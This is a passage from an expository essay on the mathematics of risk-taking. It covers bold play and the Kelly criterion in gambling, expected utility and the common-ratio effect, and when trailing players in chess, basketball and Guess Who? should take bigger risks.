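If p is exactly ½, all the steps are equal and her chance is x/a. If she starts halfway to the target, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + rˣ). At roulette r is 10/9, so if she starts with 50 units and bets one at a time, rˣ is about 194 and her chance is about 1 in 195. If she bets 10 units at a time, she is five steps from the target, r⁵ is about 1.69, and her chance is about 37%.

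Why does the size of the bets matter so much when the odds are the same? At roulette, Alice loses an average of q − p, or 1/19, of everything she stakes. She finishes with either 0 or 100 units, so her average final fortune is 100 times her chance of success. This means that

chance of success = (50 − 1/19 × average total stake)/100.

A single bet of 50 costs her 2.6 units on average. If she bets one unit at a time, she makes about 940 bets and loses 49.5 units on average, nearly all she had. With p = 0.51, she gains 2% of each stake on average. The game then lasts about 1,900 unit bets, which earn her 38 units on average and raise her chance of success from 50% to 88%.

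Luck matters less as the number of bets grows. After 100 unit bets at roulette, Alice's average loss is about 5 units and the standard deviation is about 10, so she could easily be ahead. After 900 bets, the average loss is 47 units and the standard deviation is only 30. As in Samuelson's series of coin tosses, the average grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

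### Bold play

In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when p is ½ or less. A bold player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 75 units, for example, Alice stakes 25. If she loses, she stakes her remaining 50. Her overall chance of reaching the target at roulette is therefore p + qp = 72.3%.

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, sets out the proof as a series of exercises. Let V(x) be her chance of success with x units if she plays boldly. If she makes one bet of a different size y and then goes back to bold play, her chance is

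p × V(x + y) + q × V(x − y).

If this is never more than V(x), one departure from bold play can't help her. Two can't either, since the second doesn't help wherever the first has left her, and the same goes for any number. So we only need to check single departures. For example, if Alice has 50 units and stakes 25 before playing boldly, her chance is p × 72.3% + q × 22.4% = 46.1%, which is less than the 47.4% she gets by playing boldly from the start.

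The difficult part is checking the inequality for every fortune and every bet. If the target is 1, a bold player with less than ½ either doubles her money or loses it, so V(x) = p × V(2x). With more than ½, she either reaches the target or drops to 2x − 1, so V(x) = p + q × V(2x − 1). These two rules reduce the inequality for eighths of the target to the inequality for quarters, then halves, and finally 0 and 1, where it is obvious. Some steps add a term proportional to p − q, which preserves the inequality as long as p is at most ½. Every other fortune is as close as you like to a fraction of this kind, and V has no jumps, so the inequality holds there too.

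Bold play is not the only optimal strategy. Suppose Alice has 60 units. A bold player would stake 40, but she could put 50 aside and play boldly with the other 10, trying to turn them into 50. If she loses the 10, she stakes the 50 all at once. Either way, her chance of reaching her target at roulette is 56.5%, and she stakes an average total of about 67 units. There are infinitely many such strategies. Siegrist (2025), in *Statistics and Gambling, Part 2*, adds that for most starting fortunes, some of these strategies use bets as small as you like. Small bets are a mistake only if they increase the average total stake.

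### When bold play fails

Many casinos limit the size of a bet. If the limit divides evenly into the target, as 20 and 25 do into 100, Alice should still bet as much as is useful and allowed. But Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that this can be wrong for other limits.

Suppose the target is 100 units, the limit is 30 and Alice has 49. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19 left, and three wins in a row take her to 38, 68 and 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When the chance of winning each bet is very small, a fourth win is so unlikely that she should stake 29. Schweinsberg (2018) proved in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that bold play is not optimal for any p below ½ if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. He left the question open for most rational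 fractions.

The target may also grow. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) describes a Mr. G, who has $20,000 and will be killed at dawn unless he repays a loan shark $100,000. He can gamble at the loan shark's casino, but every bet increases the debt by a fixed percentage. If the bets are even-money and unfavourable, he should play boldly. But if a win pays twice the stake and the debt grows by between 50% and 200% per bet, bold play is not optimal. Few real debts grow that fast, so this exception matters less in practice than betting limits.

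The theorem also assumes that Alice has no better way to get the money. *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) lets the player work for wages instead of betting. (This is Sheldon Ross, not the Ross who wrote *Adding Risks*.) If p is below ½ and she wants to reach her target in the shortest average time, she should always work. If she can work only when she is broke, she should bet boldly the rest of the time.

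### Favourable odds

Ross also proved that unit bets are optimal when p is ½ or more and all bets must be whole units. He remarked that everyone seemed to know this but nobody seemed to have published a proof. His argument uses the same test as for bold play. If Alice stakes k units once and then returns to unit bets, her chance does not rise as long as

p × rᵏ + q × r⁻ᵏ ≥ 1.

For k = 1, the left side is q + p = 1. When p is above ½, the left side increases with k, so any larger bet lowers her chance.

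If the casino accepts even smaller bets, she can bring her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes. At p = 0.51, she has a 98.2% chance of turning 50 units into 100 if she bets half a unit at a time. If she bets a tenth of a unit at a time, she fails about once in 500 million attempts, but each attempt takes about 25,000 bets.

Reversing the roles of Alice and the casino shows which strategies are worst. Unit bets give her the lowest chance of success at unfavourable odds, and bold play is worst at favourable odds, as long as she never stakes more than she needs. However, unit bets at unfavourable odds also make the game last longest on average, which might suit someone who enjoys gambling or, as Siegrist suggests, gets free drinks.

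A player who doesn't know p can't tell which advice to follow. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) gives strategies that come close to the best possible chance whatever p is.

### Two players

A casino accepts whatever stake Alice chooses. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each try to win all of the other's money, and both choose their stakes in secret each round. In *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, Pontiggia (2005) first considers a game where Alice wins Bob's stake with a fixed probability and otherwise loses her own. Both players should then stake one unit, even the one with the worse odds, because a player's stake determines only how much that player can lose.

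In one of Pontiggia's versions of the game, a larger stake improves the chance of winning. Alice stakes A, Bob stakes B, and Alice wins with probability w × A/(A + B). If w is 1, the game is fair and all strategies are equally good. If w is less than 1, the odds are against Alice, and in the only equilibrium she stakes everything she has each round while Bob stakes one unit.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with 5 units and w is 0.9. In the first round, Alice stakes 5 against Bob's 1 and wins with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 75%. If she wins, she stakes all 6 of her units in the next round, and so on. She needs five wins in a row, and her chance of getting them is ½ × 0.9⁵ = 29.5%. If she staked one unit each time, as Bob does, her chance would be 26.8%. Bob has no reason to be bold, because staking all 5 units in the first round would give Alice a 45% chance of winning everything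 immediately.

The explanation is the same as in roulette. Alice loses 10% of what she stakes on average, regardless of how much Bob stakes. Against Bob's unit bets, she stakes an average total of about 20 units if she plays boldly, and 23 if she also makes unit bets.

Bold play against timid play is also an equilibrium in Pontiggia's other version, which weights the two players' stakes differently. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) gives general conditions under which this remains true. The conditions concern how the chance of winning depends on the two stakes.

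### Letting the winnings grow

Now suppose Alice has no target and wants to get rich. She can bet repeatedly at even money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and can stake any share of what she has.

If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 20% with every bet, faster than under any other plan. After ten bets, it is 6.2 times what she started with. But she has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times her starting money, and otherwise she has nothing. If she keeps betting, she is practically certain to go broke.

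John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a better rule while studying communication. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who hears results before the bookmakers do, over a private but unreliable wire. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler is in Alice's position.

Suppose she always stakes the same fraction s of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + s and a loss by 1 − s. After W wins and L losses, her starting wealth has been multiplied by

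(1 + s)ᵂ × (1 − s)ᴸ.

Over many bets, the share of wins approaches p, so the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average per bet of

G = p × ln(1 + s) + q × ln(1 − s).

G is highest where its slope, p/(1 + s) − q/(1 − s), is zero. This gives p × (1 − s) = q × (1 + s), or **s = p − q = 2p − 1**. With the 60% coin, Alice should stake 20% of her wealth each time, and her wealth will typically grow by about 2% per bet. Kelly showed that the highest possible G equals the rate at which the wire transmits information.

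The next table shows Alice's wealth after 100 bets, as a multiple of her starting wealth. The median is her result if she wins exactly 60 bets.

| Share staked on each bet | Median wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million |

If she stakes 40% of her wealth each time, she usually loses money even though the bet favours her. One win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and she doesn't win often enough to make up for this. Her average wealth is high only because a few very lucky runs end in enormous fortunes.

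Kelly proved that someone who stakes his fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. He noted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. His rule requires that winnings can be reinvested. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but not his winnings, should stake the whole dollar each time on whatever has the highest expected value.

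### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against the Kelly rule as general advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he conceded that after enough bets a Kelly player would almost certainly be richer than he was, but he still preferred to follow his own taste for risk. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarises his reason, that no single strategy can maximise every utility function.

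The Kelly rule maximises expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling is equally valuable. Most people are more cautious than that, according to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how people bet on a 60% coin. Suppose Alice's utility is −1/wealth instead, which gives losses more weight. She should stake the fraction s of her wealth for which (1 + s)/(1 − s) = √(p/q), or about 10% for this coin, however many bets she makes.

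Her reason is the roughly 3% chance that she will win 50 or fewer of her 100 bets. With exactly 50 wins, a Kelly player has 13% of the starting money left, while someone who stakes 10% each time has 61%. Alice can know that the Kelly player will probably finish ahead and still care more about avoiding such a large loss.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends the Kelly rule but accepts Samuelson's mathematics. He says the rule's supporters never claimed it was best for every utility function. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Starting from $1,000, the Kelly rule produced a median of $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000, but the worst ended with $18. Staking half as much lowered the median to $8,043, and only one run passed $100,000, but the worst result was $145 and the number of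 profitable runs rose from 870 to 954. Ziemba recommends smaller stakes to people who want more security.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025; this is Larry Samuelson, not Paul) shows that for most utility functions, unlucky runs still matter as the number of bets grows. Such runs become rarer, but the losses in them get worse with every bet, and the two effects have to be weighed against each other. With the 60% coin and a utility of −1/wealth, the runs that matter most are those with about 55% wins, even though Alice is less likely to see so few wins the longer she plays. Her best stake is 10%, which is what the Kelly rule would recommend for a 55% coin.

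## When can a gamble beat a certain win?

When a certain win achieves the whole goal, a gamble can at best equal it, because no plan succeeds with a probability above 1. In red and black, Alice had no certain way to reach her target, but if someone had offered her the 100 units, she should have taken them. Likewise, a chess player who can force checkmate has no reason to try a prettier attack that will probably work.

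A gamble can be better than a certain win only when that win is a smaller prize than the one Alice ultimately wants. For example, she may be sure of a point but want to win the match, or be sure of a draw but want to win the league. She then has to know how much the smaller prize improves her chance of winning the larger one.

### The rule

Let f(x) be the worth of x points for the final goal. If the goal is all or nothing, such as winning a tournament, f(x) is Alice's chance of reaching it once she has x points. A certain c points is worth f(c). A gamble that brings x₁ points with probability p₁, x₂ points with probability p₂ and so on is worth

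p₁ × f(x₁) + p₂ × f(x₂) + …

Alice should gamble if this average is larger than f(c). If the gamble brings either X points or nothing, it is better when its chance of success is above

(f(c) − f(0))/(f(X) − f(0)).

For example, suppose she can have 1 point for certain or gamble on getting 2. The chance she needs depends entirely on f:

| Shape of f | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | The gamble is better if its chance is above |
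|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Flattening | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| Steepening | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| Step at 1 point | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Step at 2 points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

If f is a straight line, only the expected number of points matters. If f flattens, so that each point adds less than the one before, a certain result beats any gamble with the same average. If f gets steeper, the gamble is better.

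In *Another take on high variance strategies*, MacIver considers when to take risks if all that matters is reaching a threshold. If the average result can be above the threshold, the best plan is to raise it above the threshold and then make the spread as small as possible. If the average falls short, more spread improves the chance of success, and does so more than an equal rise in the average when the shortfall is larger than one standard deviation.

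Suppose Alice needs 100 points and her results follow a bell curve with an average of 90. With a standard deviation of 5, her chance of reaching 100 is 2.3%. Raising the average by one point increases it to 3.6%, while raising the standard deviation by one point increases it to 4.8%. If the standard deviation is 20, her chance is 31%, and adding a point to the average helps more than adding a point to the standard deviation.

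### Points that add up, league points and the last round

Suppose a game lasts many rounds, and in each one Alice can take 1 point or a 60% chance of 2. If only the total matters and every point counts the same, f is straight. The gamble averages 1.2 points, so she should take it. In a single round it leaves her with nothing 40% of the time, but over ten rounds she ends up with less than the safe total only 17% of the time, and over a hundred rounds 1.7%. (This assumes that a bad round doesn't shrink the later prizes. If she were staking a share of her wealth, losses would compound.)

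Football leagues give 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. A team may be able to choose between a certain draw and an all-or-nothing attempt to win, which succeeds with probability p. The attempt averages 3p points, so it is better than the draw when p is above one third. English leagues gave 2 points for a win until 1981, and under that rule p had to be above one half.

Most attacks can still end in a draw. If an attack wins with probability w, draws with probability d and loses with probability l, it averages 3w + d points. This is more than 1 when 2w is greater than l, so the team should attack if its chance of winning is more than half its chance of losing. An attack that wins 25% of the time, draws 35% and loses 40% averages 1.1 points, even though it loses more often than it wins.

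In these figures, every league point has equal value, which is a reasonable assumption early in a season. On the last day, a draw may be enough to win the title, and the team should then take it however good its chances of winning the match are.

Now suppose Alice is two points behind Bob in the last round, and Bob can't score again. A guaranteed point is worthless because she still loses by one. A 10% chance of 3 points gives her a 10% chance of winning, although it averages only 0.3 points. But if second place also has a prize, f has another step. Suppose first place is worth 1, second 0.2 and third 0. If the guaranteed point would secure second place and a failed gamble would leave her third, the point is worth 0.2 and the gamble 0.1, so she should take the point.

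In backgammon, such steps can start to matter only late in a match. Either player may offer to double the stakes of a game, and the other must accept or concede the game at the old stake. Robertie writes in *Match Play* that most doubling decisions in a typical tournament match are the same as they would be for money, where every point has a fixed value. He analysed a 35-game match from Monte Carlo in 1981, and only the last three games contained doubling decisions that depended on the score.

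Near the end of a match, the difference can be extreme. If Alice needs one more point and Bob needs two, Bob loses the match if he loses this game, whatever the stake. Doubling therefore adds no risk for him, and if Alice accepts and he wins, he wins the match instead of tying the score. Tournament rules usually forbid doubling in the first game after a player comes within one point of winning the match.

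### A two-game chess match

The engineer Dimitri Bertsekas uses a chess match in which Alice is the weaker player to teach dynamic programming, a method of solving a series of decisions by working backwards from the last one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* presents the match algebraically, and Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* works through a version with numbers.

A win counts 1 point and a draw ½. Before each game, Alice can choose bold play, which wins 45% of the time and otherwise loses, or timid play, which draws 90% of the time and otherwise loses. If the match is level after two games, the players continue until someone wins a game. Timid play can't win a game, so in this sudden death Alice plays boldly and has a 45% chance of winning the match.

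Neither style is favourable. Both average 0.45 points per game, against 0.55 for Bob.

The second game is the place to start. If Alice is ahead and plays timidly, a draw wins her the match and a loss leads to sudden death, so her chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 94.5%. Bold play would give her 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 69.75%. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Score before the second game | Chance of winning the match with timid play | With bold play |
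|---|---|---|
| Alice leads 1–0 | **94.5%** | 69.75% |
| Level at ½–½ | 40.5% | **45%** |
| Alice trails 0–1 | 0% | **20.25%** |

The best figure in each row is her chance of winning the match from that score, and she can use these figures to compare her options in the first game. Timid play gives 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 20.25% = 42.5%. Bold play gives 0.45 × 94.5% + 0.55 × 20.25% = 53.7%. She should play the first game boldly, then play timidly only if she has won it.

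With this plan she wins the match outright 40.5% of the time, reaches sudden death 29.25% of the time and loses both games 30.25% of the time. She wins most matches even though she averages only 0.9 points to Bob's 1.1 over the two games. This is possible because she wins two-game matches by 1½–½ and loses them by 0–2, and a match lost by two points is no worse for her than one lost by a smaller margin.

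Even a certain draw in the first game would be worse than the gamble, because a level score gives her only a 45% chance of winning the match. Compared with a draw, winning the first game raises her chance by 49.5 percentage points, and losing it lowers her chance by only half as much. If her chances in later games stayed the same, playing boldly in the first game would beat a certain draw whenever she had more than a one-in-three chance of winning that game. This happens to be the same threshold as in the football league.

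Her advantage depends on choosing again after seeing the first result. If she had to fix both choices in advance, her chances would be:

| Plan | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| Timid in both games | 36.5% |
| Bold in both games | 42.5% |
| One bold and one timid, in either order | 42.5% |
| Bold first, then timid only if ahead | 53.7% |

Atanasov, in *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, derives the rule "timid if and only if ahead" for any match in which timid play is more likely to draw than bold play is to win. If bold play wins a game with probability w, his formulas imply that starting boldly rather than timidly raises her chance of winning the match by exactly (1 − w) × w². This is the chance that she loses the first game and then wins the next two, and here it is 11.1 percentage points.

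The least realistic assumption is that Bob can't counter Alice's choice of style. Cut the Knot quotes a reader who remarked that being able to draw under all circumstances is a considerable ability. Once Bob is behind, he will avoid quiet positions, so Alice may draw less often than usual when she plays timidly. She is still the favourite to win the match as long as timid play draws more than about 75% of the time.

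### What a utility already contains

The rules of a game determine f, but not how much $3,000 is worth to Alice. In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to measure this from a person's choices between gambles. If $4,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, Alice's utility for $3,000 is the chance of winning $4,000 that she likes exactly as much as a certain $3,000. If that chance is 85%, her utility for $3,000 is 0.85.

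The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the four conditions that make this work:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles, even if she likes them equally.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
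- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.

Anyone who meets all four conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

These utilities already include her attitude to risk. An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8, so she prefers the certain $3,000, which has a utility of 0.85, even though the gamble averages $3,200. Subtracting something from a gamble's expected utility because it is risky would count her caution twice. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't mean ignoring risk in money or points.

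People can have different reasons for the same preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory gives both the same flattening utility curve, in which a second cup adds less than the first. That seems right for the first drinker but strange for the second, who dislikes the risk.

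The economist Matthew Rabin found a more awkward consequence in 2000. Suppose Alice would refuse a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, however rich she was. The value of an extra dollar to her must then fall by at least one eleventh for every $210 she gains. Once she had gained $21,000, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth to her before. Large winnings would mean so little to her that she would also have to refuse a coin toss that could lose her $1,000, however much she could win. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a flattening curve over total wealth can't be the usual reason people refuse small bets. Samuelson's colleague gave a different reason, that a loss hurts more than a gain pleases.

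Enjoying or disliking the act of gambling is a separate matter. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately left it out of their theory, and thinks that others have often misread their utilities as a result. Including it can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that better chances of better results make a better gamble. Someone who disliked all gambling, for example, might prefer a certain $100 to a coin toss between $100 and $101, although the toss can't pay less. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* attributes the near absence of formal models of this taste to such violations.

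### A sure 3,000 or a probable 4,000

In a 1979 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 95 people nearly this choice, between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. The sums were hypothetical, and 3,000 was about a month's income for a typical family. Four out of five people preferred the sure 3,000, although the gamble averages 3,200.

Choosing the certain 3,000 is not an error by itself. Someone whose utility is the square root of the winnings values the certain 3,000 at 54.8 and an 80% chance of 4,000 at 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. Someone who needs 3,000 for the rent has an even better reason to take the certain amount.

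Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000. Both probabilities are a quarter of what they were, so both expected utilities are too. No utility function can therefore make the same person prefer the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give extra weight to certainty, and called this the certainty effect. The pair of choices is an example of the common-ratio effect, which the French economist Maurice Allais had described in 1953 with sums of 100 million and 500 million francs.

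Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 versions of the experiment with 14,909 observations. The common-ratio effect appeared in 59.4% of the versions, was absent in 30.1%, and was reversed in 10.5%. It was more likely when the two prizes were close in size, when the probabilities shrank by a large factor, and when the stakes were large but hypothetical. When the stakes were large and real, people most often made the cautious choice both times, which is consistent with expected utility.

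Careless mistakes can also produce the common-ratio pattern. Reducing the probabilities brings the two options closer together in utility, so a small error is more likely to reverse the choice. Suppose someone with no special liking for certainty truly prefers the 3,000 in both questions, but chooses it only 80% of the time in the original question and 58% in the reduced one. This person will show the common-ratio pattern about 34% of the time and the reverse pattern only 12%.

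McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to name amounts instead of making choices. For example, what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000? And what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000? Expected utility implies the same answer to both questions. People's answers varied, but showed no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky inferred.

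Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that random errors can distort these valuations too. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts the effect only if a majority chooses the certain prize and a majority chooses the larger prize once the probabilities shrink. In the models of error they study, noise can reduce a majority but can't reverse it. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier versions show the effect and 7% show the reverse. The 1979 figures of 80% and 65% would also pass.

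But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the same test to choices from the 2024 experiment, they found the effect in 10% of cases and the reverse in another 10%. They suspect that earlier researchers mostly tested prizes and probabilities that tend to produce the effect. It is probably real for questions like the original ones, but it doesn't describe how people treat certainty in general.

### Is it an error?

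The case for calling the pair of choices an error is clearest if the reduced question has two stages. In the first, Alice has a 75% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise she chooses between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, so her overall chances are 25% and 20%, as before. Suppose she holds a ticket for the 3,000 and pays a pound to exchange it for the 4,000 gamble, because she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 overall. If she gets through the first stage, the 3,000 is now certain, so she prefers it and pays another pound to change back, having spent two pounds to end up with her original ticket.

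She can avoid the second payment by foreseeing it and refusing the first exchange, or by resolving to keep to her plan. But if she foresees how she will choose, she might pay not to hear whether she passed the first stage until after she has chosen, because hearing it would change her choice. Turning down free information looks like a mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the main objections to theories that permit such preferences.

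One defence of expected utility theory is that the outcomes are not the same. Getting nothing brings regret after refusing a certain 3,000 but not after taking a long shot, so the two kinds of "nothing" should have different utilities. The choices are then consistent with the theory. But if people may always redescribe the outcomes to fit their choices, the theory no longer rules anything out.

The philosopher Lara Buchak drops independence instead. In her theory, a chance p of winning a prize, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) times the prize's utility, where r describes how much weight a person gives to good luck. For example, suppose r(p) = p/(2 − p) and utility equals the money. The certain 3,000 is then worth 3,000, while the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth only 2,667. In the reduced question, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 429 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 444. These values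 match both majority choices, although this person values every pound equally. The theory also distinguishes between the two coffee drinkers, but it doesn't solve the problem of people changing their minds between stages.

A sure 3,000 can be a sensible choice for someone who will decide once and live on the money. It is harder to defend for a player whose points add up over a hundred rounds. Taking the certain 3,000 every time gives 300,000, while the gamble averages 320,000 and falls below the safe total only about 9% of the time. Earlier studies had suggested that the certainty effect disappears when people know they will play many times. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) tested this in seven studies with 2,391 participants and found that repetition reduced the effect on average but did not eliminate it.

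## How much risk should a player who is behind take?

To win most games, Alice doesn't need a particular number of points. She needs more than Bob, whose final score is uncertain too. If there are still many separate chances to score, her final lead over him roughly follows a bell curve, and

chance of winning ≈ Φ(m/s).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of Alice's final lead, and m is negative if she expects to lose. Φ(z), the normal distribution function, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two sides score independently, s² is the variance of Alice's score plus the variance of Bob's.

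If the final margin is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, a player's chance of winning is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A larger s moves m/s closer to 0 and her chance closer to 50%, which helps her if m is negative and hurts her if m is positive. Suppose she expects to lose by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Her chance of winning is Φ(−0.6) = 27%. A riskier plan that loses by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16, is better because it wins Φ(−0.5) = 31% of the time. With that standard deviation, her chance stays above 27% as long as her average loss is less than 9.6 points. If she expected to win by 6 points, the same increase in standard deviation from 10 to 16 would cut her chance from 73% to 65%.

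Extra spread alone can't raise a player's chance of winning above 50% if m is negative. The weaker player in the two-game chess match got above 50% only by choosing a new style after seeing the first result.

### When should a weaker basketball team shoot threes?

Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, turns this into a method for choosing between tactics. If a team tries a play N times, and the play is worth v points and succeeds with probability p, its average score is vNp, with variance v²Np(1 − p). The team should choose the tactic with the highest m/s.

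In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Its opponent shoots only twos and makes 55% of them. For each possession, the formulas give:

| | Average points | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker team, shooting twos | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Weaker team, shooting threes | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| Opponent | 1.1 | 0.99 |

Suppose the weaker team is d points behind and each side has N possessions left. Then m/s is −(d + 0.1N)/√(1.99N) if it shoots twos and −(d + 0.2N)/√(2.88N) if it shoots threes. These ratios are equal when d is about 0.39N, so with 20 possessions left each, the team should switch to threes once it is about 8 points behind.

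By the time threes become the better choice, the team has probably lost anyway. At 8 points behind, either plan wins about 6% of the time, and at 15 points behind, threes raise its chance only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The switch comes so late because this team is bad at threes. If it made a third of them, they would score the same on average as twos with double the variance, and it should shoot them whenever it expected to finish behind. With 20 possessions left, the stronger opponent outscores it by 2 points on average, so it should shoot threes even when it leads by 1.

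A weaker team can also benefit from a shorter game. If the score is level and both teams take two-point shots, it has a 24% chance of outscoring this opponent over 100 possessions each, but a 41% chance over 10. Skinner finds that using up the clock can help the weaker team even when it is slightly behind, provided that plenty of time remains and its shooting doesn't get worse. The favourite should try to reduce the spread of possible results. If a team with a lead must give its opponent either 1 point or a 50% chance of 2, it should give up the point.

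The variance formula assumes that each play is independent of the others. Skinner cites an analysis that found this fits the shots of nearly every professional player. If successes came in streaks, the true spread would be larger. The bell curve is also inaccurate when only a few plays remain, since a team that is 3 points behind with one shot left needs a three whatever m/s is. And if the team shoots nothing but threes, defenders will adapt and the percentages will change. Allowing for this usually leads to a mixture of shots instead of a sudden switch.

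*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) reports a study in which players took more risks when they were behind, as they should, but also when they were far ahead.

### Guess Who?

In the children's game Guess Who?, each player has a secret character, and the players take turns asking yes-or-no questions about each other's. The first to narrow the candidates down to one wins. Splitting the remaining candidates in half with each question keeps the average number of questions as low as possible, but Nica (2016) proved in *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* that a player who is far enough behind should ask a riskier question.

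Let p(n, r) be the chance of winning for the player about to ask, who has n candidates left while the rival has r. A question that covers c of the n candidates gets the answer yes with probability c/n, which leaves c candidates. Otherwise n − c are left. Then it is the rival's turn, so

p(n, r) = the largest value, over all c, of (c/n) × (1 − p(r, c)) + ((n − c)/n) × (1 − p(r, n − c)).

A player who gets down to one candidate has won, so p(1, r) = 1 and p(n, 1) = 0. (A question of any size is always possible, for example by asking whether the character's name comes before "Maria" in the alphabet.)

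Suppose Alice has 16 candidates left, Bob has 4, and it is her turn. Two simpler cases come first:

- If the rival has 2 candidates left, the rival's next question will settle the game. The player must win now by naming one character, so p(n, 2) = 1/n.
- A player with 4 candidates, facing a rival with r of them, does best to halve if r is at least 3. The rival then has one guess, so p(4, r) = 1 − 1/r.

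If Alice halves her candidates, she has 8 left and it is Bob's turn. He wins with probability p(4, 8) = 7/8, so her chance of winning is 1/8, or 12.5%.

If she asks about only 2 candidates, the answer is yes with probability 2/16. She then has 2 left and will win on her next turn, so Bob has to guess at once. He is right a quarter of the time, and she wins the other three-quarters. If the answer is no, she has 14 left, Bob halves, and she gets one guess with a 1/14 chance. Her overall chance is

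1/8 × 3/4 + 7/8 × 1/14 = 5/32, or **15.6%**.

If the player who is behind asks a question that cannot cut her 16 candidates to 2, her chance of winning is exactly 12.5%. Unless she gets down to 2, Bob can halve his own candidates without gambling, and she has one guess left, so her overall chance is the same however she divides the 16. If she does get down to 2, Bob has to gamble too.

The general rule depends on which band each player's number of candidates falls into: 2, 3–4, 5–8, 9–16, 17–32 and so on. If Alice is in the same band as Bob or a lower one on her turn, she should ask a question that halves her candidates. If she is in a higher band, she should ask about as many candidates as the largest power of two below Bob's number, however many she has herself. For example, she should ask about 4 if Bob has 8, and about 16 if he has 20.

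A yes to such a question takes her into the band below Bob's, which is just enough to put him behind. A question about fewer candidates would be less likely to get a yes. Nica therefore describes the trailing player's best plan as taking the smallest risk that could let them catch up. This is more cautious than bold play at roulette, where the gambler stakes as much as is useful.

Going first is a large advantage. With the 24 characters of the standard game, the first player wins 63% of the time if both play perfectly.

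Nica compares the game to companies racing to release a product, and to the race to the Moon. After Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, the Soviet Union launched its N1 rocket in February 1969 despite its engineers' warnings, and again that July. Both launches failed, but that doesn't show they were mistakes, because a good long shot usually fails. Using the model to judge whether they were sensible would require an estimate of their chances of success.

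### Tournaments with one prize

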